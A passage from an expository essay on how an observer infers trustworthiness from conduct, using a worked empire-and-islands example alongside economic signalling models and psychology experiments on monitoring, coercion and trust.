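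A short crackdown does not solve this. In the example, an opportunist with a clean record who returns to cheating would lose at most 4.6 after one period of enforced honesty and 6.5 after two. The loss exceeds the gain from cheating only after three periods, when it reaches 9.3, and even then suppliers must expect buyers to trust them soon for honesty to last. Tirole likewise finds that a one-period campaign can fail, though he cautions that he shows only by example, without a general proof, that corruption rises more easily than it falls. In the 1994 version, he describes newcomers as suffering from the "original sin" of their elders and derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

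The model only partly fits the empire. Each of Tirole's suppliers is one of many and behaves well to protect its own record, whereas the coastal state may be important enough to change the region's reputation by itself. The shock also has a permanent effect only if buyers don't recognise newcomers. The empire presumably knows which islands it has never dealt with, so it is less likely to confuse a new island with an old cheat. It could still fall into a similar trap if its captains kept poor records or didn't share them.

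### What keeps a reputation in place

In Tirole's model, the same conditions can lead to either trust or distrust, which suggests that a sudden change in expectations might be enough to switch between them. In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) instead assumes that the cost of good work drifts randomly over time and that workers can repair bad records. Under these assumptions, the current cost and the group's existing reputation together determine how its members behave.

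The group's reputation affects how much an individual record reveals. Suppose half of all workers are capable of good work, and the others have good records 20% of the time by luck. If 80% of the capable workers have good records, an employer puts the chance that a worker is capable at 0.8 after seeing a good record and 0.2 after a bad one. If only 30% of the capable workers have good records, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.47, so a good record helps a worker much less. Levin compares this to malpractice suits, which harm a doctor more when patients believe that only careless doctors are sued.

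Levin finds that a group with a good reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, while members of a group with a bad reputation may not make an effort until good work becomes much easier. He applies the same reasoning to discrimination in hiring, where a modest improvement in a group's access to education may not change what employers expect. The result depends partly on his choice to consider only strategies in which workers try at least as hard when good work becomes easier or their group's reputation improves. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), a model of people who cooperate to earn a good reputation, similarly finds a tipping point between cooperation and defection when people judge others by their whole group's reputation.

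### When sharing a reputation improves conduct

A shared reputation does not always weaken the incentive to behave well. Neeman and colleagues (2019) compare two firms that sell under separate names with two that share one. A competent firm can pay to improve its chance of making a good product, and an incompetent one cannot. Customers see the two most recent results under each name, but when the firms share a name, customers don't know which firm produced which result.

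Suppose that half of all firms are competent, that a competent firm which invests succeeds 90% of the time, and that success is impossible otherwise. If a firm has its own name, a single success proves that it is competent. Another success cannot improve its reputation, so the firm is tempted to save the cost of investing. If two firms share a name, a success proves only that at least one of them is competent. Each firm still gains from another success, because customers then put the chance that the firm they are dealing with is competent at 0.83, compared with 0.58 after a failure.

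Over a longer period, though, each firm can rely on the other to maintain the shared name's reputation. Neeman and colleagues find that sharing a name tends to strengthen incentives when firms care enough about the near future relative to the distant future. If success proves competence, as in this example, sharing works best when customers already think most firms are competent. If failure proves incompetence, sharing helps when customers start with a low opinion of firms, because one failure no longer ruins a firm's prospects.

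The coastal state's agreement resembles that last situation if only an untrustworthy state would break it. But the empire's initial estimate of 0.55 is neither very low nor very high, so these results don't settle whether a shared reputation would help. The number of islands also matters. When Neeman and colleagues extend their analysis to more than two firms, they find that free-riding increases with group size, and a shared name outperforms separate ones over a narrower range of conditions. However, Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, show that a shared name can give customers enough information to make a good reputation worthwhile for producers too small to build one alone. A group of tiny islands that the empire seldom visits might benefit too, if it is small enough that each island's conduct still affects what the empire thinks of the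 rest.

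## Conduct the observer knows is meant to influence it

The empire might refuse to conclude anything from the coastal state's good behaviour, reasoning that the state kept the agreement because it knew the empire was watching and wanted the empire to think well of the islands. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020) describes the same doubt about politicians who cosponsor bills or issue symbolic executive orders to show that they share their constituents' preferences. Every politician would seem to want to send this message, whatever his real views, and political scientists have often concluded that such gestures are meaningless.

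An act can help distinguish trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones, even though a motive they all share cannot. The empire observes the act, and the likelihood ratio depends on how often each kind of state performs it. An untrustworthy state may want to look honest, but not enough to let a cargo of silver sail away.

### How imitation changes the calculation

The imitation rate, *m*, is the share of untrustworthy states that behave well because the empire is watching. The earlier calculations assumed sincere conduct, so *m* was 0. Suppose *m* is 0.5 instead. If 80% of the region's states are trustworthy, the coastal state keeps the agreement with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If only 30% are, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.67 to 0.9/0.65, or 1.38, so a kept agreement raises the empire's confidence that most states are trustworthy to only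 0.581. The empire's estimate that an unknown island is trustworthy becomes 0.581 × 0.8 + 0.419 × 0.3 = 0.590, just short of the 0.6 it needs, so it arms its ships.

A breach is as informative as before. Half of the untrustworthy states that would have broken the agreement now keep it, which halves the probability of a breach under both hypotheses, to 0.1 and 0.35. The ratio of the two is still 0.286, so a breach still lowers the estimate to 0.411.

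| Imitation rate | Likelihood ratio of a kept agreement | Estimate for an island if kept | Estimate if broken | Chance of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.67 | 0.664 | 0.411 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 1.79 | 0.621 | 0.411 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.590 | 0.411 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.568 | 0.411 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | no breaches occur | 0% |

The objection is fully correct only in the last row. At an imitation rate of 0.25, the empire knows that some states are only imitating good conduct, allows for it, and still rightly leaves its weapons at home. Good conduct raises the estimate above 0.6 as long as the imitation rate is below about 0.41.

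The constant 0.411 depends on the assumption that trustworthy states never break an agreement. If one in ten attempts to keep an agreement fails by accident, for instance because drunken dockers rob a ship, a breach lowers the estimate to 0.439 without imitation and to 0.457 when half of the untrustworthy states imitate. The second figure is higher because accidents make up more of the breaches. If every untrustworthy state imitated, all breaches would be accidents and the empire would learn nothing from them either.

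The empire may also be unsure what the imitation rate is. Only the average of the possible rates matters for a single observation, but their spread matters too when the empire watches several states. If the empire knows that the rate is 0.5, ten kept agreements in a row raise its estimate for an island to 0.781. If it instead thinks that either all untrustworthy states imitate or none do, with equal probability, two kept agreements raise the estimate to just over 0.600. The estimate then falls to 0.563 after ten, because an unbroken record has become good evidence that all untrustworthy states imitate. A single breach would rule that out, and the good conduct before and after it would again count as evidence of trustworthiness.

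In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) find something similar when a principal watches an agent over time and must decide when to end the relationship. The principal sees a noisy measure of performance, which the agent can secretly manipulate at a cost. The principal often ends the relationship after a spike in expected performance. As both sides become extremely patient, the principal gets no useful information from the measure.

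### Separating, pooling and partly pooling outcomes

Game theorists distinguish three outcomes by how differently the types act. In a separating outcome, each type acts differently, so the observer can tell them apart (*m* = 0 in the example). In a pooling outcome, all types act alike (*m* = 1). In a partly pooling or semi-separating outcome, some untrustworthy agents imitate the trustworthy ones and others don't. In *Information Revelation Through Signalling*, Deori (2022) measures informativeness by how many of a sender's signals are truthful, and uses this measure to characterise when each kind of outcome exists.

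Which one arises in the example depends on what an untrustworthy state gives up and gains by imitating a trustworthy one. Suppose an unarmed policy towards the islands is worth 4 to the coastal state, perhaps because the empire would also withdraw its garrison from the harbour. A trustworthy state has no interest in plunder. If plunder is worth 5 to an untrustworthy state, it won't give up 5 to gain 4, so the types separate.

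If plunder is worth only 1, about 41% of untrustworthy states imitate in the stable outcome. If none did, the empire would go unarmed after every kept agreement, and an untrustworthy state could gain 4 by giving up 1. If they all did, the empire would learn nothing from a kept agreement and would arm anyway, so they would give up the plunder for nothing. With about 41% imitating, the empire's estimate after a kept agreement is exactly 0.6, which makes it indifferent between arming and going unarmed. It goes unarmed a quarter of the time, which makes an untrustworthy state indifferent too, since a one-in-four chance of 4 is worth the same as the plunder.

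When the coastal state's conduct was sincere, watching it was worth about 0.9 per island to the empire on average. Here it is worth nothing on average, because even after good conduct an unarmed approach is worth no more than an armed one. Watching still changes the empire's beliefs, and sometimes its policy.

Full pooling can last if the empire begins with a better opinion of the region. Suppose its initial estimate for an island is 0.65. The empire will then go unarmed by default, but a breach would deter it. Every untrustworthy state that values plunder at less than 4 therefore keeps the agreement. Good conduct only has to keep the empire's estimate from falling, and the empire learns nothing from seeing it.

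### Why a difference in cost keeps a signal informative

The types separated when plunder was worth 5 because keeping the agreement met Spence's condition that the better type should lose less by sending the signal. Lecture notes from the London School of Economics, *Signaling and Screening* (2009), add that this difference allows infinitely many outcomes in which the observer learns each sender's type. In Spence's job-market example, any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education separates the workers by productivity. If employers expect 1.1 units, a high-productivity worker ends up with 1.45 after paying for his education. If they expect 1.9, he ends up with 1.05, and the employers learn the same thing about him.

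An honest coastal state could be in the second position. If the empire has come to expect lavish proof of good faith, it may read anything less as a bad sign, even though a smaller gesture would have been enough. Competition can also be wasteful. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, find that when N candidates compete in a winner-take-all signalling tournament, they waste all but 1/N of the surplus. Nine states competing this way for a single imperial favour would waste eight ninths of the surplus.

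When too many untrustworthy states keep the agreement for it to be convincing, a trustworthy state can do something harder to copy, such as letting imperial officers search its warehouses without notice. This would somewhat inconvenience an honest state, but a state that lives by robbing other people's ships would also have to stop robbing them. If this reduces the share of untrustworthy states willing to imitate a trustworthy one from 50% to 20%, a state that does both raises the estimate for an island to 0.628, which is enough for an unarmed approach.

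An observer with its own sources of information depends less on signals. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who can partly judge workers directly, though some employers judge better than others. In this model, some highly productive workers do not signal. An empire with good spies might similarly recognise an honest state that had made no special effort to look honest.

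### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between two kinds of evidence available to an observer, signals and indices. *Robert Jervis*, a later profile of him, describes signals as statements of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap". It describes indices as evidence of how the actor will behave that the actor can't adjust at will, because doing so would require too great a sacrifice or because the evidence is too integral to what the actor is. Jervis combined Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves with Thomas Schelling's on the credibility of threats.

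An ambassador's speech about friendship is a signal in this sense. A coastal state's lack of warships, and of timber to build any, is an index, at least of whether it can attack a fleet. Keeping the harbour agreement is a signal in Spence's broader sense, but if it means giving up plunder worth 5, it is closer to what Jervis called an index.

Whether something works as an index also depends on what the actor knows. If the coastal state learns that the empire counts its warships, it can hide some up a river. Evidence may have seemed hardest to fake only because nobody had a reason to fake it until the empire began to rely on it.

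Observers also disagree about which indicators to believe. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that individual biases and organisational interests influence the choice, and predicts that a state's political leaders and its intelligence agencies will rely on different indicators. A coastal state might impress the emperor's envoys but not the admiral who decides whether to arm the ships.

### Signal jamming

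So far the coastal state could only keep the agreement or break it, but conduct is often a matter of degree, and every agent can improve its result somewhat by trying. In signal jamming, an agent tries to distort what an observer infers, and the observer anticipates this and allows for it. The standard model is the economist Bengt Holmström's account of career concerns, in which a manager works hard today so that employers will think him able tomorrow. Heinsalu (2018), a corrigendum to Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, corrects some mathematical errors in that paper and finds that the results are qualitatively the same.

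The model starts from a simple sum:

result = quality + effort + noise.

Neither side knows the agent's quality in advance. Suppose the empire scores how well the harbour serves its ships each season. It expects an average quality of 5, and quality and noise both have a variance of 4. If nobody made an effort, the empire would give the score a weight of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, because on average half of any difference from 5 would be due to quality and half to noise. A score of 7 would then raise its estimate of quality from 5 to 6.

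Now suppose the coastal state can make an effort *e*, which lowers its payoff by *e*²/2, and each point on the empire's estimate raises its payoff by 2. One unit of effort adds one point to the score and so half a point to the estimate, for a gain of 1. The state therefore increases its effort until the loss from another unit equals that gain, which happens at *e* = 1. The empire can do the same calculation, so it expects an effort of 1 and subtracts it from the score. A score of 8 now counts as 7 and leads to the same estimate of 6 as before.

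So the empire isn't fooled, and it learns as much about quality from the score as it would have without the effort. The effort has left the coastal state 0.5 worse off. But stopping would leave it worse off still. If it made no effort and scored 7, the empire would still subtract 1, treat the score as a 6 and estimate its quality at 5.5. The state would avoid the loss of 0.5 but miss out on a reward worth 1. It would be better off if it could convince the empire that it wasn't trying, but it can't, because once the empire believed that, the state would start trying again.

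The state makes less effort if it cares only about the islands. If the correlation *r* between their quality and its own is 0.253, as before, raising the empire's estimate of the state by half a point raises its estimate of the islands by 0.126, and the effort worth making falls from 1 to about 0.25. Effort also falls as the empire learns more. After nine seasons, the weight the empire gives to a new score drops from 1/2 to 1/11, and the state makes less than a fifth of its original effort even if it values its own reputation as much as before.

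Jamming leaves the evidence intact because every agent raises its result by the same amount, so a better harbour still tends to score higher than a worse one. In the harbour agreement, by contrast, the most a state can do is keep its word. The untrustworthy state therefore matches the trustworthy one, and the empire can't tell them apart by subtracting a common amount from both. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that this "pooling at the top" can happen whenever agents' actions have an upper limit and agents have strong reasons to reach it. The scored version would also lose information if most harbours could reach the maximum score.

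### When the incentive to distort varies

To do the subtraction, the empire must know how much effort to expect. It may not, because some states need imperial favour badly and others hardly care. A high score could come from a good harbour that made little effort or from a worse one that made a lot. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik analyse this problem with agents who differ in natural action and gaming ability. An agent's natural action is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, which is close to disposition as used here. Its gaming ability is how easily it can improve on that. In slides on their later work, *Improving Information*, they take gaming ability to include skill at manipulation, private gain from better treatment and willingness to cheat.

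If effort varies in a way the observer can't see, the variation acts as extra noise. In the harbour example, suppose effort still averages 1 but has a variance of 4 across states and is unrelated to quality. The weight on the score falls from 4/8 to 4/12. The empire still subtracts 1 from the score, but a score of 8 now raises its estimate only from 5 to 5.67.

The weight affects the distortion as well, because agents have less reason to manipulate a result that matters less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* has an example with no other noise, in which natural actions and gaming ability both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. An observer who doesn't expect manipulation gives the result a weight of 1. Agents then manipulate in proportion to their gaming ability, which doubles the variance of the results and makes 0.5 the best weight. But at 0.5 the agents manipulate less,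 so the best weight rises to 0.8. Only a weight of about 0.68 is the best one given the manipulation it causes. At that weight, the observer's average squared error is about 32% of what it would be with no information about the agent, whereas without manipulation there would be no error.

If gaming ability did not vary, the observer would subtract the manipulation and lose no information, as in Holmström's model. When it does vary, the observer loses information, and higher stakes make the loss worse. In *Muddled Information*, stronger incentives to take high actions make agents' actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. The empire might then learn from the coastal state's score mostly how badly the state wants to please it. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing an agent's actions to more observers can leave existing observers less well informed.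 If a second empire began to read the harbour's scores, the coastal state would have more reason to improve them, and the first empire could learn less from them.

A borrower can improve their credit score by spreading spending over several cards, which reduces the share of each credit limit in use without making default any less likely. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) analyses scores that combine several features that borrowers can distort in this way. If all borrowers could distort a feature equally well, the lender would subtract the distortion. When their ability to do so differs, the lender can't distinguish a sound borrower who distorts it a little from a riskier one who distorts it a lot.

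### Reacting less in order to learn more

Since agents distort less when the result counts for less, an observer may learn more by promising in advance to underreact to it. In Frankel and Kartik's example, an observer who can make such a promise does best by giving the result a weight of about 0.59 rather than 0.68. The observer's average squared error then falls from about 32% to 29% of the original uncertainty. The promise is hard to keep because once agents have responded to the lower weight, their results are more informative, and the observer would like to raise the weight to 0.74.

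The gain is larger in some other cases. If the agents with the worst natural actions are also the best at gaming, which seems plausible for untrustworthy states, the result can be almost useless to an observer who cannot commit and almost perfectly informative to one who can. This is possible but shouldn't be expected, because it requires that correlation to be extreme and manipulability to be at a particular level.

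The harbour agreement is a simpler example. When plunder was worth 1, the empire went unarmed after a quarter of kept agreements, and 41% of untrustworthy states imitated trustworthy ones. Suppose the empire instead announces that it will draw lots after each kept agreement and go unarmed slightly less than a quarter of the time. Untrustworthy states then gain more from plunder than from imitation, so they take the plunder, and a kept agreement raises the estimate for an island to 0.664. The empire is unarmed almost as often as before, but it now gains about 0.2 per island on average instead of nothing. It is tempted to ignore the lots, because going unarmed looks profitable after every kept agreement. If states expected it to give in, the untrustworthy ones would start imitating again.

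Ball suggests a way to avoid the temptation when there are several features to judge. An intermediary sees them all and passes on only a combined score. The score underweights some features to deter distortion and overweights others to stay right on average. The lender would react differently if it could see the details, but it sees only the score. Similarly, an emperor might receive a single grade for each harbour from a minister and never see the reports behind it. This method doesn't help when there is only one feature to observe.

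In Deori's model, by contrast, the observer always learns more when the sender chooses its strategy first than when the observer does. So whether the empire should announce a policy or wait depends on how the coastal state's signals work. In either case, the empire would gain little from announcing a policy it could not keep.

### Protest and the citizens who stay at home

A protest is a deliberate attempt to influence a powerful observer, and political leaders seem to learn from it anyway. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) explains how this can be rational. In the model, each citizen has some private information about whether a policy is good. Protesting takes time and effort, and citizens could free-ride on others who do it. Some still protest, and the leader uses the size of the protest to decide whether to change the policy.

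Lohmann divides citizens by how much they care about the outcome. Some extremists protest regardless of their information, to manipulate the leader. Others stay at home in the hope that an uninformed leader will decide in their favour. Nearly indifferent moderates also stay at home, because protesting isn't worth the trouble to them. Activist moderates care enough to protest but do so only if their own information points that way, so only their protests inform the leader. The leader allows for the extremists and changes the policy if the estimated number of activist moderates protesting is above a threshold.

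Suppose 1,000 people live under a new tax. Of these, 100 are extremists who will march against it regardless, 300 are moderates who will march only if it has hurt them, and 600 will stay at home whatever happens. If the tax is harmful, it hurts 60% of people, and 280 march. If it is mostly harmless, it hurts 20%, and 160 march. The leader subtracts the 100 extremists and can tell which kind of tax it is from whether 180 or 60 moderates marched. The leader also learns about the 600 who stayed at home, since the tax hurts them at the same rate.

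The extremists are in the same trap as the hard-working harbour. The leader expects them to march and subtracts them from the turnout, so their marching doesn't raise the leader's estimate of how many moderates are angry. But if 40 of them stayed at home, the leader would underestimate the number of angry moderates by 40. The subtraction works only if the leader knows roughly how many extremists there are. A crowd of 250 could be 70 extremists and 180 moderates under a harmful tax, or 190 extremists and 60 moderates under a harmless one. Variation in the number of extremists confuses the leader just as variation in gaming ability does.

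Lohmann's related work varies who the observers are and what they can see. In *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*, the observers are voters, who count the activists before an election and then decide whether to replace the incumbent. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), people can act for or against the status quo, and the policymaker also learns from those who abstain. In the tax example, 120 moderates staying home is as informative as 180 marching.

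The empire can likewise discount agreements kept by states that depend on it. In the earlier example, it had seen eight of ten small states keep their word and was 99.5% confident that most states in the region were trustworthy. If it learns that three of those eight depend on imperial grain and would have kept any agreement, it should ignore them and count five out of seven. Its confidence then falls to 92%, and its estimate for an unknown island falls from 0.798 to 0.758, still well above 0.6. But if all eight had depended on its grain, the two breaches would be its only evidence, and the estimate would be 0.338.

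## How great power changes what the observer can learn

States that depended on imperial grain would have kept any agreement, so the empire learned nothing from their good conduct. An empire that can ruin any small state has the same problem with all of them. Suppose an untrustworthy state gains 5 by breaking an agreement and raiding the empire's ships, but loses 100 if the empire burns its harbour, which happens after one breach in ten. The state loses 10 on average from each breach, more than the 5 it gains, so it keeps the agreement even if it doesn't care what the empire thinks of it or anyone else.

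If the threat deters 95% of untrustworthy states, the imitation rate *m* is 0.95. The likelihood ratio of a kept agreement is only 1.03, so seeing one raises the empire's estimate for an island from 0.55 to 0.553. The empire would need to see sixteen different states in a row keep their word to raise the estimate above 0.6, whereas one kept agreement was enough when conduct was sincere.

A breach would still lower the estimate to 0.411, but only about 2% of states commit one. With the one-in-ten accident rate used earlier, about four fifths of breaches would be accidents, and a breach would lower the estimate only to 0.527. Compliance under threat gives the empire no reason to think worse of a state.

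### What conduct can still reveal

The threat works only if the actor expects the empire to discover and punish what it did. Suppose an imperial officer reads in an old harbour log that the coastal state once returned a drifting cargo when it thought nobody was watching. No untrustworthy state would have done that out of fear, so the estimate for an island rises to 0.664, as it did with sincere conduct. This depends on the state's own belief about being watched. If 30% of untrustworthy states would have suspected a hidden observer and returned the cargo for that reason, the estimate rises only to 0.614.

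Help that requires sacrifice and that the empire never asked for is also informative. Suppose the coastal state's fishermen row out in a storm to save an imperial crew, which no treaty requires. If 20% of trustworthy states and 2% of untrustworthy ones would do this, the rescue raises the estimate to 0.645. Staying ashore lowers it only to 0.537, because most trustworthy states would stay ashore too. Rescues provide this evidence only while they are voluntary. Once the empire begins to punish harbours that attempt none, they become another form of compliance.

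The empire can also learn from restraint when the actor had a real chance to gain. A state with no boats shows nothing by leaving an offshore wreck alone. But if the empire's fleet is away at war and the coastal state leaves a rich, unguarded depot alone, fear explains less of that restraint than usual, though it may still explain some. If a quarter of untrustworthy states would hold back because they expect the fleet to return, the estimate rises to 0.621.

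### How people read compliance

Several experiments have examined whether people allow for constraint when they judge others. In Strickland's "Surveillance and Trust" (1958), participants supervised two fictitious subordinates who did similar work, and monitored one more closely than the other. According to Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang's *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (2018), these participants trusted the less monitored subordinate more. It was reasonable to trust that subordinate more than the other, since good work is better evidence of trustworthiness when it is less closely monitored.

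Malhotra and Murnighan found a similar effect of binding contracts in 2002. When people complied after agreeing to a contract, observers attributed their compliance to the contract, and trust developed less. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting process. If they rely on a verbal promise, each chief executive learns to trust the other over years of compliance, whereas if they sign a contract, each assumes that only the contract restrains the other. Studies of real contracts between firms have found more mixed results, probably because a contract can also help partners coordinate and get to know each other.

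Kipnis's "Does Power Corrupt?" (1972) describes an experiment in which 28 business students remotely supervised and judged workers. Half had powers such as raising pay or transferring a worker, and half could only use persuasion. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, reports that Kipnis's managers with powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers, and that they rated their workers lower than the other managers did. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. About 79% of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 35% of those with powers.

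Managers who had offered more money had some reason to think the money explained the effort, so crediting pay was not necessarily a mistake. The lower ratings are harder to justify, because effort under pressure should leave a manager's opinion of a worker unchanged.

MacLellan searched for a published direct replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked specialists in the field, but found none. His own pilot had seven participants, far too few to detect a difference in ratings. He reports that managers almost never used their powers, but he seems to have counted only threats, since every manager who could offer a raise did. The apparent contrast with Kipnis's result is therefore weak evidence that management has changed.

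### When observers allow too little for constraint

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) found the opposite problem. In the first experiment, 51 Duke University students read a short essay for or against Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). Some learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. The second experiment presented the text to 97 students as a debating speech.

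| | Estimate after pro-Castro text | Estimate after anti-Castro text | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, writer chose | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| First experiment, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Second experiment, writer chose | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Second experiment, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

When the side was assigned, the gap fell by only about half, although it should have nearly disappeared because an assigned side should reveal little about the writer. The students had noticed the constraint, since those in the second experiment who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. In a third experiment, with 125 men and recorded speeches on racial segregation, assigned speeches again strongly affected the estimates, even though the speakers had received a list of ready-made arguments.

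If the empire made a similar error and gave coerced compliance half the effect of sincere conduct, its estimate for an island would rise from 0.55 to about 0.607. It would then send unarmed ships, even though, at the correct estimate of 0.553, doing so would lose an average of about 1.2 per island.

Some of the remaining gap may have been reasonable, since writers still chose how to make the assigned case. Jones and Harris expected no effect if the speaker had merely read out a prepared text under strong constraint. They also tested half-hearted compliance, and found that students judged a speaker who gave a balanced speech when told to attack Castro as more favourable to Castro than one who gave the same kind of speech when told to defend him. The empire might learn more from how grudgingly a harbour serves its ships than from the fact that it serves them. But Jones and Harris also suggested,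 as a hypothesis for later research, that people's errors grow as constraints get tighter, which would make the most powerful observers the most prone to them.

Schweitzer and colleagues compared trust with what people did when nobody was checking. In their first study, 80 pairs at an American university played a repeated game in which one player could pass points to another. The points quadrupled, and the second player decided how many to return. In some pairs, both players knew in advance which rounds the first player could check. The second players cooperated in 88% of the checked rounds and 35% of the unchecked ones. The first players passed points in 94% of the checked rounds and 83% of the unchecked ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

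In a second study, with 42 pairs in Singapore, some of the first players predicted what their partners would do and were paid for correct answers. Their predictions were wrong in 45% of unchecked rounds, and 83% of those errors were too optimistic. Each act of compliance they saw in a checked round made them 4.3 percentage points more likely to trust in an unchecked one, while each failure to comply made them 16.7 points less likely. They were right to react more strongly to bad conduct in checked rounds, but they still lost about $3 for every $6 they risked in unchecked rounds. In a third study, some players could also see how partners in other pairs behaved, but they also lost money in unchecked rounds.

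These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Strickland showed that people discount compliance when they see a reason for it, as did Malhotra and Murnighan. Jones and Harris, and later Schweitzer and colleagues, showed that people can discount it far too little.

### From students to states

The players in Singapore had little power over each other, and it isn't clear whether more power would have made them more or less trusting. An abstract quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power* reports that powerful people more often wrongly believed that others felt allied to them, and that those who believed this tended to lose their power. But *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* cites a 2012 study by Inesi, Gruenfeld and Galinsky as finding that powerful people are more cynical. *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) proposes that people who depend on others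 see them as trustworthy partly to ease their anxiety. A secure empire would have no such anxiety to ease. An insecure one might be even more suspicious, since Rice Business describes leaders who trust even helpful colleagues less when their power feels unstable.

Carleton College's *Factors Possibly Contributing to Findings of Correspondence Bias* says that researchers have replicated Jones and Harris's finding for over 30 years, though mostly with American students. One possible cause it lists is the mental effort needed to revise a first impression of someone's disposition. A government with analysts, archives and months to think could make that effort more easily than a student reading one essay. A state's disposition may also change with its ruler, so judging it is different from judging one person's opinion of Castro. The experiments show that intelligent people easily make this mistake,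 but they don't measure how often governments do.

Evidence from real employees also suggests that imitation rates vary. The Innovation Growth Lab summarises a field experiment, published by Nagin and colleagues in 2002, in which researchers varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees took advantage when they could, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. The difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them. An observer should therefore not assume that everyone who complies would cheat if left alone. But an employer can at worst dismiss people, so an empire that burns harbours probably faces a much higher imitation rate.

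### Tests by the observer

A powerful observer can create the situations it wants to see. The empire could let an apparently abandoned ship drift near the harbour and have someone watch from the cliffs. Returning the cargo would be excellent evidence of trustworthiness if no untrustworthy state suspected a test. But untrustworthy states that suspect one will return the cargo too, and if more than about 41% of untrustworthy states return it, the empire's estimate stays below 0.6.

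Great power also lowers the suspicion needed to spoil a test. Suppose the cargo is worth 20, and a state caught stealing it must give it back and lose another 100. An untrustworthy state will leave the cargo alone if it thinks the chance of a test is more than one in six. If the penalty is 1,000, a 2% chance is enough. With a penalty of only 20, the state would steal unless it thought a test more likely than not, so the empire would learn more about the state. But the empire would have to promise leniency in advance, and it might not want to keep that promise once it had caught a thief.

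Frequent tests also make unobserved conduct less informative, because a state that knows the empire arranges them will treat every unguarded cargo as a possible test. This hurts an honest state, which cannot prove that it would have returned the cargo if it had not suspected a test.

Random inspection avoids one of these problems, because agents who can't tell when the observer is looking must behave the same way whether it looks or not. In Schweitzer and colleagues' first study, some of the second players did not know which rounds would be checked. They cooperated in 71% of rounds when the chance of a check was 40%, and in 83% when it was 80%. Because they couldn't tell the rounds apart, their behavior in the checked rounds was representative of their behavior in the unchecked ones. But it only showed how people behave when there might be a check, and the 35% figure from the other pairs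 suggests that many would have behaved worse had they been sure there was none. If the empire's unarmed ships will be out of reach of help, it needs to know how islands behave when they are sure they aren't being watched.

### How distrust can confirm itself

An observer's precautions can provoke the conduct it fears. Suppose 40% of trustworthy islands would resist an armed fleet because they take it for an invasion, and 60% of untrustworthy islands would resist too. Resistance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 and should lower the empire's estimate that another island is trustworthy only from 0.55 to 0.524. If the empire ignores its fleet's effect and treats resistance like a sincere breach of an agreement, the estimate falls to 0.411, which seems to justify arming the next fleet more heavily.

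Research on work gives some support to both halves of this cycle. *The Effects of Dependence and Trust on The Decision to Electronically Monitor* (Alge and Ballinger, 2002) links lower trust in subordinates to closer monitoring. *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which two workers had unequal responsibility for a manager's earnings. Workers with less responsibility made less effort if the manager had chosen the division than if a random device had, although their wages were the same. Learning that the manager trusted them more had a smaller and less robust positive effect. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara) cites research in which enforcing cooperation weakened people's own motivation to do so. A manager who saw only the reduced effort might conclude that the initial distrust had been right.

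Distrust can last even if nobody turns hostile. Suppose 80% of the islands are trustworthy, so an unarmed approach would gain the empire 5 on average. The empire initially estimates 55% and therefore sends armed ships. Honest and dishonest islands both obey, so the empire learns almost nothing from each visit and arms for the next one. In Tirole's model, distrust persisted because it gave opportunists no reason to be honest, whereas here it can persist even if the islands were honest all along.

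A deliberate trial could end this. The empire loses 1.25 on average by sending one unarmed ship. It has a 0.55 chance of an honest reception, which would raise its estimate to 0.664 and make an unarmed approach to each later island worth about 1.6. The trial is thus worth about 0.9 on average for each later island, which outweighs the loss if there are at least two. An empire can also withstand the loss of a ship, which the coastal state perhaps could not. It may still refuse the trial if it wants to look tough, and the trial fails if the islanders think the ship is a test. The more pessimistic empire from the start of the example, which gave the favourable hypothesis only a 30% chance, would need two honest receptions in a row before its estimate passed 0.6. It would have to risk more ships to correct its mistake, and would need many more islands ahead to justify the risk.

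## What a calculated choice shows about others who reason alike

When an untrustworthy state keeps an agreement to impress the empire, its conduct is evidence of how untrustworthy states behave when they want to impress an empire, though not evidence that the state is honest. Some of the islands may soon be in the same position, so the empire can learn something about them even from good conduct that it knows to be insincere.

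### The argument, with an example

The argument assumes that the coastal state cooperated because of a line of reasoning, for example that weak states fare better when a strong one thinks well of their region. It also assumes that the islands face a similar situation and are likely to come across the same reasoning and give it about the same weight. If so, the coastal state's cooperation is evidence that the islands will cooperate too, whether or not any of them is sincere.

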